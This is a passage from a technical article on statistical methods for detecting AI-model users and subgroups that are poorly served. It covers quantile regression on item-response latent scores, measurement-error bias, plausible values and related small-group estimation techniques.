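| 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.54 | 0.90 |

At the 0.10 quantile, group B scores 0.90 logits lower than group A. On an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the assistant would succeed 35% of the time for a user at group A's 0.10 quantile and 18% of the time for one at group B's. About 30% of group B scores below −0.64, compared with 10% of group A. The means are equal because the best-served members of group B score higher than those of group A.

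Quantile regression adds nothing if one group's scores are lower by a constant amount. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and group B's mean is 0.4 logits lower than group A's. The gap is then −0.4 at every quantile, and a regression on the mean estimates it more precisely. With 100 users in each group, the standard error of the gap is 0.07 for the mean and 0.12 for the 0.10 quantile.

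In real data, the slopes can be similar at every quantile or differ between quantiles. *Linear Model and Extensions* regresses nine quantiles of children's heights on their parents' heights, using Francis Galton's 19th-century records, and gets nearly parallel lines. In US census data from 1980, an extra year of education went with about the same percentage increase in wages at every quantile. By 2000, the increase was larger at the upper quantiles than at the lower ones. A regression on the mean would have described the 1980 data well but missed the difference in 2000.

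### Groups that the data do not record

Quantile regression can compare only the groups and contexts in the data. Suppose 90% of users have a mean score of 0, and the other 10%, who speak a dialect that the assistant handles poorly, have a mean of −2. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 0.10 quantile of all users' scores is −1.23, but it would be −0.64 if the data left out the dialect speakers.

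If the evaluator recorded only age and education, and the dialect were equally common at every age and education level, both coefficients would be zero at every quantile. The low intercept would show that some users are badly served, but not who they are. To find out, the evaluator could read the conversations of the lowest-scoring users, form a hypothesis about what they share, and record that characteristic for a new set of users.

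### Changing the scale

The logit scale is partly a convention, and an item response model with a different curve could stretch some parts of it more than others. If an increasing function h rescales θ, the 0.10 quantile of h(θ) is h applied to the 0.10 quantile of θ. Rescaling therefore preserves the order of two groups' quantiles but can change the size of the gap between them.

The order of two means has no such guarantee. For the two groups with equal means, a latent score of θ converts to odds of success of e^θ on an item with a difficulty of 0, and to odds of failure of e^(−θ).

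| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latent score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean odds of success | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Mean odds of failure | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| 0.10 quantile of latent score | −0.64 | −1.54 |
| 0.10 quantile of odds of success | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The assistant serves group B better when measured by mean odds of success, but worse when measured by mean odds of failure. The 0.10 quantile is lower for group B on both the latent scale and the odds scale, but the size of the gap differs. It is 0.90 on the latent scale and about 0.31 on the odds scale.

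Economists have argued about the same problem in surveys of happiness, where the numbers on the scale are also partly arbitrary. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that researchers cannot use the standard models to tell which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups' variances are exactly equal. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, recommend comparing medians instead. They note that the order of two means stays the same under every increasing rescaling only if one group has at least as large a share of people above every possible score (first-order stochastic dominance). Neither group in the example meets this condition, because group B has more very high scores and more very low ones.

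Rescaling can also change which of two gaps is larger. Suppose the 0.10 quantiles are 0 for group A and −0.9 for group B in the browser, and −1.5 and −2.6 in the app. The gap in logits is larger in the app, at 1.1 compared with 0.9. But on an item with a difficulty of 0, these scores correspond to success rates of 50% and 29% in the browser, and 18% and 7% in the app. The gap in percentage points is therefore larger in the browser, at 21 compared with 11. An evaluator should check both scales before reporting that a group's disadvantage is worse in one context.

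The guarantee also holds only if the rescaling is the same for everyone. If some items are harder for group B than for others with the same latent score, the distortion affects only group B and can change the order of the quantiles.

### Quantile curves that cross

The computer fits each quantile separately, so the results can contradict one another. Suppose an evaluator models users' scores by their English proficiency, x, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gets these two lines:

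0.05 quantile = −2.0 + 0.25x

0.10 quantile = −1.4 + 0.15x

The lines cross at a proficiency of 6. At 8, the 0.05 quantile is 0 and the 0.10 quantile is −0.2, which implies the impossible result that 5% of these users score below 0 while 10% score below −0.2.

Any two straight lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, but this does no harm outside the range of the data. Crossing within that range may result from having too little data or from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, propose estimating many quantiles at each value of the predictors and sorting them from lowest to highest. They prove that the sorted curve is closer to the true curve than the unsorted one is. In the example, sorting just the two estimates would make the 0.05 quantile −0.2 and the 0.10 quantile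 0.

Sorting the estimated quantiles does not help when a straight line fits the data poorly, so they recommend starting with a more flexible curve. The estimated quantiles cannot cross when the model estimates each one separately for every combination of group and context, because the quantiles of a single set of scores are always in order.

### How precise a low quantile is

For independent users, the standard error of a quantile is approximately:

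standard error = √(τ(1 − τ) / n) / f

Here n is the number of users and f is the density at the quantile, which is the share of users per logit near it. With 100 users and a τ of 0.10, about ten users should fall below the true quantile, but chance could easily make it seven or 13. In a thin tail, where scores are sparse, the seventh-lowest and 13th-lowest scores are far apart, so the estimate is imprecise.

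The table gives the standard errors for 100 users drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and about how many users are needed to reduce each error to 0.10.

| Quantity | Standard error with 100 users | Users needed for 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 100 |
| Median | 0.13 | 160 |
| 0.10 quantile | 0.17 | 290 |
| 0.05 quantile | 0.21 | 450 |
| 0.01 quantile | 0.37 | 1,400 |

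The standard errors are proportional to the standard deviation. In the example with equal means, the gap of 0.90 would have a standard error of 0.22 with 100 users in each group, so the evaluator would almost certainly detect it. With 20 users in each group, the standard error would be about 0.50, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

A separate cluster of badly served users can make the standard error of a low quantile much larger. In the dialect example, the 0.10 quantile lies in the sparse region between the dialect speakers and everyone else, and its standard error with 100 users is about 0.51. The 0.05 quantile lies in the middle of the dialect speakers' scores and has a standard error of about 0.27. Choosing two or three low quantiles in advance is therefore better than relying on one.

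In practice the evaluator has to estimate the density too. *Linear Model and Extensions* compares three ways of calculating the standard error in simulations with 200 observations. The bootstrap worked best, while a method that estimates the density directly seemed biased.

### Extreme quantiles

The formula assumes that errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful in the far tail. With 100 users, the 0.01 quantile depends on the one or two lowest scores, so the 0.37 in the table is only a rough guide. As a rule of thumb, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, suggest using the normal distribution only if the number of users times τ, divided by the number of coefficients, is at least 30. The model with group, context and their interaction has four coefficients, so it would need 1,200 users at the 0.10 quantile and 12,000 at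 the 0.01 quantile.

Even 30 may be too few if the tail is long. In one of their examples, with 200 observations from a distribution with very long tails, the normal approximation was clearly worse than their alternative even when 40 observations lay below the quantile. In simulations in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), the usual confidence intervals also contained the true value too rarely at extreme quantiles when the distribution had short tails and was close to normal.

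The ordinary bootstrap also fails for extreme quantiles, but a modified form of subsampling works. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 users and wants the 0.01 quantile, which has ten users below it. The evaluator draws many random subsamples of 81 users and calculates the 0.12 quantile of each, which also has about ten users below it. The spread of these estimates around the full sample's 0.12 quantile, measured relative to the distance between neighbouring quantiles, indicates how uncertain the 0.01 quantile is. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* advises calculating both this kind of interval and the normal one, since a large difference between them is a sign that the data are too sparse for the normal one.

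### Several rows for each user

If each user works with two models in two scaffolds, the data have four rows per user, which are not independent. *Linear Model and Extensions* illustrates the effect with data from Project STAR, an experiment on class size in schools. Being in a small class raised the median test score by 6.5 points. The standard error was 1.12 assuming pupils' scores were independent, and 1.66 allowing for correlation within classrooms. Fewer than half as many independent pupils would give the same standard error as the larger figure. The standard error for the difference between girls and boys hardly changed, because most classrooms contain both.

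The same is likely to happen with users. A user's first language is the same in all of their rows, so ignoring the repetition would make the gap between language groups seem much more certain than it is. The scaffold varies within each user's rows, so the standard error of its effect may change little when the repetition is accounted for.

*Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (Hagemann, 2014) presents a bootstrap for such data. It applies one random disturbance to all the rows in a cluster, recalculates the coefficients, and repeats this many times. In the paper's simulations, the bootstrap performed well even with few clusters, whereas tests that used a formula for the standard error could produce far too many false positives. The method also gives a confidence band for a whole range of quantiles at once, which helps protect against false positives when an evaluator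 examines every level from 0.05 to 0.50 and reports the most striking gap.

To find the worst-served users rather than the worst rows, an evaluator should first combine each user's rows into one score, or analyse each model and scaffold separately.

Some models for repeated data, including one that Koenker describes, give each individual a separate intercept. This is useful for studying how a change of context affects a typical user, but it can make badly served users harder to find, because the intercepts absorb lasting differences between users.

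### Many small groups

Failures may affect only people who belong to several groups at once. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' paired biographies, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell sharply only for the less educated Iranian. A regression without interaction terms would have predicted lower accuracy for everyone with little education and everyone from Iran.

Including every interaction leaves little data for each combination of characteristics. Five languages, four age groups, three levels of education and two contexts make 120 combinations. With 6,000 users spread evenly, each combination has 50 users, of whom only five fall below its 0.10 quantile. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 logit, each estimated quantile has a standard error of about 0.24 logits. Even if the assistant served all 120 combinations equally well, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.6 logits too low. Testing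 each combination at the 5% level would also produce about six false alarms.

The evaluator can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, but a combination would then need to score about 0.85 logits below the rest to count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which evaluators also use to flag items, is less strict because it allows a small share of false discoveries.

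Leaving out the interactions reduces the number of coefficients from 120 to 11. Under the rule of thumb, the 0.10 quantile would then need 3,300 users instead of 36,000, but the model could miss failures like the one in Claude 3 Opus. A compromise is to include the interactions but add a penalty that shrinks small coefficients to zero. Koenker reports no consensus on how strong the penalty should be, and considers valid confidence intervals even harder to calculate afterwards. The penalty is also most likely to remove the smallest groups' gaps, since the data provide the least evidence for them.

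A second round of data collection is a better way to confirm suspected failures. The evaluator could take the ten lowest-scoring combinations from the first 6,000 users and recruit 300 new users for each. These 3,000 people would reduce the standard error of each quantile to about 0.10. With only ten tests to correct for, a gap of about 0.28 logits would be significant. The new estimates would also avoid the bias that comes from picking the lowest of 120 combinations, if the evaluator leaves out the original users' scores.

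## Quantile regression when the outcome is itself an estimate

Evaluators cannot observe a user's latent score, so they have to run the quantile regression on estimates of it. Errors that would average out in a mean do not average out at a low quantile, so they can create a gap between two groups that the assistant serves equally well, or hide a real gap.

### How shorter tests create a gap

Suppose the true latent scores in each of two groups are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator has results on 64 well-matched items for each user in the first group, but only about six for each user in the second. The standard errors are then about 0.25 and 0.8 logits, so the error variances are about 0.0625 and 0.64.

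If the errors are independent of the true scores, the two variances add. Unshrunk estimates, such as maximum likelihood scores, have a variance of 1.0625 in the first group and 1.64 in the second. The 0.10 quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the 0.10 quantiles of the estimates are −1.32 and −1.64. The group with fewer items looks 0.32 logits worse at that quantile.

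Posterior means produce the opposite error, because they pull estimates towards the average. Here the posterior mean is the unshrunk score multiplied by 0.94 in the first group and 0.61 in the second, which makes the second group look 0.24 logits better.

| Score used | 0.10 quantile, 64 items per user | 0.10 quantile, six items per user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −1.28 | −1.28 | 0 |
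| Unshrunk estimate | −1.32 | −1.64 | −0.32 |
| Posterior mean | −1.24 | −1.00 | +0.24 |

The distortion also affects counts of badly served users. In the second group, 10% of users have true scores below −1.28, but 16% have unshrunk estimates below that threshold and 5% have posterior means below it.

Recruiting more users makes the false gap more convincing. With 100 users in each group, the gap of 0.32 is about as large as its standard error. With 1,000 in each group, the gap is 3.6 times its standard error, and an evaluator would report it with confidence.

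Real groups often differ in this way. Speakers of a less common language may supply fewer prompts, and a hard test measures badly served users less precisely even when everyone answers the same items. Rescoring the first group on six randomly chosen items per user is an easy check. If the gap then disappears, the difference in test length probably caused it.

### Why the mean escapes

A regression on the mean shows no gap in this example if it uses unshrunk estimates. The errors average zero in both groups, so they only make the estimated means less precise. With 100 users, the standard error of the second group's mean rises from 0.10 to 0.13.

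The difference comes from the loss functions. In ordinary regression, an error with variance σ² adds σ² to the expected squared distance between a score and every candidate value, so the best candidate doesn't change.

With the check function, the expected loss added by the error depends on the candidate. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.8, it adds 0.32 to a user's expected loss when the candidate equals the true score, but only 0.04 when the candidate is one logit away. The error therefore adds more loss to a candidate in a crowded part of the distribution than to one in a sparse part, which moves the minimum into the tail.

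Posterior means can bias even a regression on the mean. Suppose the second group's true mean were −0.5 and the evaluator shrank everyone's score towards 0. The group's average posterior mean would be about −0.30, which understates how much worse the assistant serves that group.

### How equal error hides a gap

Giving both groups equally long tests solves only part of the problem. In the earlier example of two groups with equal means, the standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.2, and the gap at the 0.10 quantile was −0.90. If every score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard deviations of the estimates become 0.94 and 1.44. The gap shrinks to −0.64 because the same error widens the narrower distribution more.

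In *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that, in a model with one predictor, error in the outcome keeps every estimated slope strictly between the smallest and largest true slopes. Differences in slope between quantiles therefore look smaller than they are, which they call compression bias. In one of their simulations, the true slope was 1.11 at the 0.10 quantile and 2.46 at the 0.90 quantile. With a large error in the outcome, quantile regression gave 1.37 and 2.11 on average, so the difference shrank by nearly half. Each simulated dataset had 100,000 observations, which rules out small samples as the cause.

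They then re-examined how much an extra year of education raises wages, using census data on white American-born men in their forties. People misreport their wages, so the outcome contains error. After the correction, the return to education in 1980 varied more across quantiles than the standard estimate had shown, and already rose towards the top of the wage distribution. The correction made no significant difference for 1990, but for 2000 it raised the estimated return at the 98th percentile by 17 percentage points.

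The application shows that the bias can matter in real data. But most of the change was among the highest earners, so the application gives little indication of how much a correction would change a lower tail.

### Plausible values

Testing agencies have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s. They want to know how scores are distributed in a population, but each pupil answers only part of a large set of items. So they assign each pupil several plausible values, which are random draws from the posterior distribution of the pupil's latent score.

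Random draws from each user's posterior distribution restore the spread that posterior means lose. In the group with six items per user, the posterior means have a variance of 0.61, and each user's posterior distribution has a variance of 0.39. The draws therefore have a total variance of 1, and their 0.10 quantile is −1.28, the correct value.

Wu (2005), in *The Role of Plausible Values in Large-Scale Surveys*, compared the methods on simulated tests taken by 2,000 students whose true scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

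| Score used | Variance, 20 items | 0.10 quantile, 20 items | Variance, three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.00 | −1.28 | 1.00 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.46 | −1.44 | 2.35 |
| Posterior mean | 0.78 | −1.11 | 0.36 |
| Plausible values | 1.00 | −1.28 | 1.00 |

Plausible values gave the right answer even with three items, which measure any one student very imprecisely. This worked because the simulation drew the true scores from a normal distribution, as the model assumed. The model only had to estimate the mean and variance, and 2,000 students were plenty for that.

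To use plausible values in a quantile regression, the evaluator would:

1. Fit an item response model together with a population model, which describes how latent scores are distributed in each group and context.
2. Calculate each user's posterior distribution from their item results and their group's distribution.
3. Draw one value for every user, and repeat to get several complete sets. Five is common.
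4. Run the quantile regression on each set and average the coefficients.
5. Combine the ordinary sampling variance with the variance between sets.

Monseur and Adams (2009), in *Plausible Values*, give the formula for the last step:

total variance = U + (1 + 1/M) × B

Here M is the number of sets, U is the average sampling variance, and B is the variance of the estimates between sets. Suppose five sets give gaps of −0.20, −0.26, −0.23, −0.31 and −0.25, each with a standard error of 0.12. The average gap is −0.25, U is 0.0144 and B is 0.00165. The combined standard error is 0.128. A single set would give an unbiased estimate, but its standard error would omit the uncertainty from measurement.

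According to Wu, including the group in the population model does not build in the difference to be tested, because the model will estimate a difference close to zero if the groups do not differ. But if the groups have different means, two users with identical results will get different plausible values, on average, when they belong to different groups. Plausible values are therefore suitable for describing groups but not for deciding whether the assistant serves a particular person badly.

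### Why spread must differ by group

The accuracy of plausible values depends on the population model used to generate them. The model in Wu's two-group illustration lets the means differ but gives both groups the same variance. According to Monseur and Adams, the model for PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, also used a constant variance around its predictions. Assuming constant variance may do little harm to a comparison of means, but it can remove the difference that a quantile regression is meant to detect.

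To see how much, suppose the two groups with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.2 are equally large, every score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the population model fits one common variance of 0.845.

| Score used | Group A, 0.10 quantile | Group B, 0.10 quantile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −0.64 | −1.54 | −0.90 |
| Unshrunk estimate | −1.21 | −1.85 | −0.64 |
| Plausible values, common spread | −1.04 | −1.31 | −0.27 |
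| Plausible values, separate spreads | −0.64 | −1.54 | −0.90 |

If the model assumes the same spread for both groups, plausible values understate the gap more than the uncorrected estimates do. The model attributes group B's lowest scores mostly to measurement error and draws values closer to the average, while the values it draws for group A are too spread out.

In simulations, Monseur and Adams found the same kind of bias when the population model left out a different variable, the student's school. They generated students in 80 schools, with a true variance between schools of 0.4. Plausible values from a 20-item test gave an estimate of 0.24 when the model ignored schools and 0.40 when it included each school's average.

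The population model must therefore include every term in the later regression. PISA's model left out interactions between students' characteristics. If an evaluator did the same and the assistant served group B badly only in the phone app, the plausible values would understate how badly it served them there.

Software is another obstacle. The neural item response model that *Laplace-PSN-IRT* extends produces only point estimates. The extension adds approximate uncertainty without retraining the model, but an evaluator would still need to add a population model with a separate spread for each group before drawing plausible values for users.

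### Estimating each group's spread directly

The evaluator can also skip the individual scores. A joint model estimates the items and each group's distribution from the response matrix in one step. For the example with a browser and a phone app, it would assume that latent scores are normally distributed with:

mean = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × context + β₃ × group × context

standard deviation = exp(γ₀ + γ₁ × group + γ₂ × context + γ₃ × group × context)

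The exponential keeps the standard deviation positive. If γ₁ is 0.875, scores in the browser are 2.4 times as spread out in group B as in group A. The 0.10 quantile in each group and context is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, so no separate quantile regression is needed.

*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) uses the same form for cross-cultural surveys that ask a single question with ordered answers. It sets one group's standard deviation to 1 and estimates the others relative to it. When there are many items, Bock and Aitkin's grid algorithm can fit the joint model if each group has its own weights on the grid.

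The joint model uses short tests efficiently. In the example with six items per user, it would estimate the 0.10 quantile with a standard error of about 0.20 from 100 users. Ordinary quantile regression would achieve 0.17 if it had the true scores. The joint model comes close because it assumes a normal distribution, which lets it use data from every user, including those near the middle, to estimate the tail.

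The joint model can also use responses from users who fail every item, even though these users have no finite maximum likelihood score. If six items each have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a user with an ability of −1.5 has a 30% chance of failing them all.

The model must account for measurement error correctly, because it treats any remaining variation as real differences between users. If the six items came from two passages, and results on the same passage had a residual correlation of 0.2, the error variance would be about 0.90 instead of 0.64. A model that assumed independent items would then put the 0.10 quantile at −1.44 instead of the true value of −1.28. The anchor items must also have the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups, since a group can appear to have a wider spread of ability if the items discriminate more sharply in that group.

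Assuming normality is the larger risk when searching for badly served users. In the earlier dialect example, 90% of users had a mean score of 0 and the other 10% had a mean of −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Suppose the evaluator does not know who speaks the dialect, and every score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Method | Estimated 0.05 quantile |
|---|---|
| True scores | −2.00 |
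| Unshrunk estimates | −2.21 |
| Unshrunk estimates, rescaled to the correct variance | −1.60 |
| Plausible values from a normal population model | −1.52 |

Both corrections are further from the truth than the uncorrected estimates. They get the overall mean and variance right, but they spread the cluster of badly served users across a smooth curve. The joint model with a single normal distribution would have the same weakness. A mixture of two normal distributions would fit this case, but the evaluator would need more users to estimate it. With six items per user, the two clusters might also be hard to tell apart.

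The rescaling in the third row multiplies each score's distance from the mean by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variance due to real differences. It worked well in Wu's main simulation, where it changed the maximum likelihood estimate of the 0.10 quantile from −1.44 to −1.26. But when the test was much too easy for the students, the corrected variance was 0.89 instead of 1, because many students had perfect scores. A test that is much too hard for badly served users would cause the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

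### Correcting the loss or the distribution

Other corrections keep the quantile regression and are designed to remove the effect of the error. They do not require true scores to be normally distributed, but they need more data or stronger assumptions about the errors.

A corrected loss function compensates for the extra loss that the estimation error adds. The evaluator looks for a function of the estimated score whose average, over all possible errors, equals the check loss for the true score. For squared loss, subtracting the error variance σ² is enough. But the check function has a sharp corner, so Ma, Peng and Fu (2018), in *Quantile Regression of Latent Longitudinal Trajectory Features*, replace it with a smooth curve and then correct the curve.

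They developed the method for a trial of two insulin treatments for diabetes. The outcome was how fast each patient's blood sugar measure was falling, which they had to estimate from a few visits. A patient with few visits is like a user with few items, and the method allows the error variance to differ between patients. In their simulations, using the estimated rates without correction gave biased results, while the corrected loss performed well.

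The method needs unshrunk estimates whose errors average zero and follow a known type of distribution, either normal or the heavier-tailed Laplace. The evaluator must also know how the error variance differs between users, up to a common factor. Standard errors from the item response model could supply this, but they are rough for short tests, and users who fail every item have no finite score to correct. The evaluator must also choose how much to smooth the loss. Less smoothing keeps the curve closer to the true loss but makes the correction larger and less stable.

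Deconvolution instead estimates the distribution of true scores from the distribution of estimated scores. The variance of the true scores is the variance of the estimates minus the error variance, 1.64 − 0.64 = 1. Estimating the whole shape means finding a distribution that would match the observed estimates after adding the known error. With this much error, many different shapes produce almost the same distribution of estimates, so it is often impossible to tell a small cluster of very low scores from a smooth tail.

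Hausman and colleagues combine this idea with quantile regression. Their method jointly estimates the coefficients at all quantiles and the error distribution. For each person, it accounts for how much of an unusual outcome is likely to be error and how much reflects the person's real position in the distribution. In their main simulation, its average bias was 0.6% and 1.5% for the two slopes, compared with 12% and 22% for ordinary quantile regression.

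Their proof requires at least one continuous predictor, such as age, and errors that are independent of both the predictors and the true outcome. The errors in latent scores are not independent if one group answers fewer items or if the test measures low scores less precisely. An evaluator could try giving each user a separate error distribution based on the item response model, but the proof does not cover this.

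The amount of data needed is also a problem. When errors are normal, the bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. Going from 1,000 users to a million would halve that bound, whereas the standard error of a mean would fall by a factor of about 32. Hausman and colleagues had between 60,000 and 98,000 people in each census year, far more than could be recruited for most AI evaluations.

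A joint model with a separate spread for each group seems the best starting point for most evaluations. The evaluator should fit both a single normal distribution and a mixture in each group, and treat a low quantile as uncertain if the two give different estimates of it. Corrected losses and deconvolution are better suited to large datasets with at least a few dozen items per user, though with that many items the error is smaller and the correction matters less.

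### Growth percentiles in American schools

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied quantile regression to latent scores from AI tests. The closest large-scale precedent is the student growth percentile, which many US states have used to report pupils' progress and sometimes to evaluate teachers. It is calculated from test scores that states typically produce with item response models.

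A growth percentile compares a pupil's current score with those of pupils who had similar scores in earlier years. A pupil at the 70th percentile did as well as or better than 70% of them. Too few pupils have exactly the same past scores, so the method uses quantile regression to fit 99 curves, which predict the 1st to 99th percentiles of the current score from past scores. It then gives the pupil the percentile of the curve nearest their score.

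Wells, Sireci and Bahry, in *Estimating the Amount of Error in Student Growth Percentiles*, tested the method on 100,000 simulated pupils, with scores and errors modelled on Massachusetts English tests. They calculated each pupil's true growth percentile from error-free scores, then added measurement error 100 times, recalculating the percentile each time. The middle 68% of estimates ran from 29 to 78 for a true percentile of 56, and from 5 to 37 for a true percentile of 10.

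Massachusetts labelled growth percentiles below 40 as low and those above 60 as high. About 38% of simulated pupils received the wrong label, and a pupil with a true percentile of 38 was mislabelled 53% of the time. Using three earlier years of scores instead of one barely reduced the errors.

The errors were so large because pupils with the same past scores differ little in their true current scores. In the simulation, true scores in grades 5 and 6 correlated at 0.90. Among pupils with the same true score in grade 5, true grade 6 scores had a standard deviation of only about 6 points on a scale from 200 to 280. An error of a few points could therefore wrongly rank a pupil above or below many of the others.

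The estimates were also too high for pupils with low true percentiles and too low for those with high ones. This comes from the same widening of the distribution that made the low quantile too low in the example of unshrunk scores. In the group with six items per user, a user whose true score is at the 10th percentile has a typical estimate at the 16th, because chance errors push some other users' estimates below theirs. Users who belong in the lowest tenth therefore look less extreme than they are, even though the estimated cutoff for that tenth is too low.

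The method's defenders dispute how serious this is. Damian Betebenner, who developed growth percentiles, had earlier estimated the typical standard error at about 6 percentile points. Wells and colleagues argue that his estimate was too low because he added simulated error to scores that already contained error, which exaggerated how much pupils' true growth varies. The Center for Assessment (2021), a consultancy that supports the method, rejected a claim by Sireci and colleagues that one might as well flip a coin. It gave the example of a pupil with a percentile of 50 and a 68% range of 35 to 65, and argued that a teacher could be fairly confident the pupil did not have low growth.

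Even that more favourable range covers almost a third of the scale. It may be enough to tell very low growth from very high growth, but it is a weak basis for labelling one pupil. A short test is a similarly weak basis for naming individual users as badly served. Averages over a class or group are more precise, although averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction.

Growth percentiles also have error in the predictors, since past test scores are estimates too. Among pupils who all scored 240 last year, those at a high-achieving school are more likely to have scored below their true level. They will tend to outscore the others this year, so their growth percentiles will be too high on average, and their teachers will look better than they are. One proposed remedy, simulation-extrapolation, adds more error to the past scores, records how the results change, and extrapolates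 back to estimate the results with no error. It reduces the bias from past scores but does not correct the error in the current score.

An evaluator would face this second problem when using an estimated characteristic, such as a user's English proficiency from a short quiz, to predict how well the assistant serves them. Random draws do not automatically solve it. In *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, Jerzak and Jessee (2026) show for ordinary regression that drawing values of a latent predictor without using the outcome often produces more bias than ignoring the error. They treat a joint model of the predictor and the outcome as the benchmark where feasible.

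A predictor can also mislead when users choose its value, as when people who struggle with an assistant give up and use it for fewer hours. Su (2026), in *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable*, extends the method of Hausman and colleagues to such cases. The extension requires another variable that changes how much people use the assistant but is unrelated to how well it would serve them, such as a randomly assigned usage allowance. Su has so far tested the extension only in simulations.

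## Other ways to find and measure weak subgroups

A table of average scores by group already shows which groups an assistant serves worse on average, and this is the strongest objection to combining item response theory with quantile regression. Poole-Dayan and colleagues needed only averages to find Claude 3 Opus's low accuracy for a less educated Iranian user, and Seshadri and colleagues found the gap between dialect groups the same way. If the groups answered comparable items, the table requires no item response model and anyone can check it.

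Averages are less good at detecting a problem that affects only a few members of a group. Suppose 5% of a group's users each lose 40 points out of 100, and other users' scores have a standard deviation of 5. The group's average falls by only 2 points, and detecting this reliably takes about 250 users in each of two groups. Detecting the problem by counting users who score more than 20 points below the norm takes about 160 per group. The count also distinguishes this problem from one where every user loses 2 points, which would lower the average by the same amount.

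Such a count describes the lower tail without quantile regression. Regression is useful when the evaluator has to adjust for several characteristics at once, and the item response model is useful when users bring items of different difficulty. If neither applies and each user has enough items to keep chance failures rare, a table of averages and low-score counts is sufficient.

### Averages for small groups

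A group's own average is unreliable when it has few results. The evaluator can instead predict the group's success rate from related groups, but the prediction will be wrong if the group is unusual. An empirical Bayes estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × prediction

w = A / (A + V)

Here V is the sampling variance of the group's own average, and A is the variance of true success rates around the predictions. To estimate A, the evaluator averages the squared gap between each group's own average and its prediction, then subtracts the average V.

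Suppose an assistant answers 12 of 20 tax questions in Amharic correctly, or 60%, while results on related topics and languages predict 80%. The sampling variance V is 0.6 × 0.4 / 20, or 0.012. If A, the variance of true success rates around their predictions, is 0.004, then the observed rate gets a weight w of 0.25 and the estimate is 75%. With 500 questions and the same 60% success rate, w would be 0.89 and the estimate 62%.

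*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on four small language models, grouping benchmark questions mostly by topic. On multiple-choice questions, its mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of plain group averages and 20% lower than that of the predictions alone. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. Confidence intervals were about 20% narrower. The method did slightly worse than plain averages on one set of BIG-bench tasks, where most groups were large enough for plain averages to work well.

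These figures are averages over all groups, and the method can do worse for the unusual group that an evaluator is looking for. If the true rate for the Amharic tax questions is 60%, the method's estimate from 20 questions will be about 15 points too high on average, while the group's own average will typically be off by only 11 points. An evaluator should report both the estimate and the group's own average, and collect more data wherever they differ widely.

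### Mixed models and the Rasch model

A generalized linear mixed model can separate differences between AI models from differences between questions. A simple version is:

log-odds of success = model effect + question effect

The model effects are fixed unknowns, and the question effects are random draws from a normal distribution. The question effect is the item's difficulty with the sign reversed, so this is the Rasch model with random items. Bock and Aitkin's algorithm instead averages over the respondents and treats the items as fixed. Random items suit AI benchmarks, which often have many questions and few models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses the same form to compare human and AI peer reviewers, with a random effect for each scientific paper.

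The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models for AI evaluation. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind.

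The evaluator calculates generalized accuracy from a mixed model by averaging the success probability over the distribution of question effects. If an AI model has a 73% chance of success on a question of average difficulty, and question effects have a standard deviation of 2 logits, its generalized accuracy is about 65%. The average is lower than 73% because easy questions can raise the probability by at most 27 points, while hard ones can lower it by up to 73.

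Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, adds that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from question to question on word problems about tables of penguins, and more between attempts at the same question when the models judged whether arguments were valid. A developer would look for the difficult questions in the first case and the source of the inconsistency in the second.

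For a single assistant, an evaluator could replace the model effect with a group effect and a random effect for each user. If the estimated variance of the user effects is close to zero, the low scores are probably due to chance. This approach usually assumes the same variance in every group, so the evaluator should let the variance differ between groups, as in the joint model.

### People as test items

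Xu, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory*, apply item response theory with the roles changed. In their method, Fair-IRT, predictive models are the respondents and individual people are the items. Each entry in the response matrix measures how little a model's prediction changes when the evaluator switches a protected characteristic such as sex:

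fairness score = 1 − |prediction for one sex − prediction for the other|

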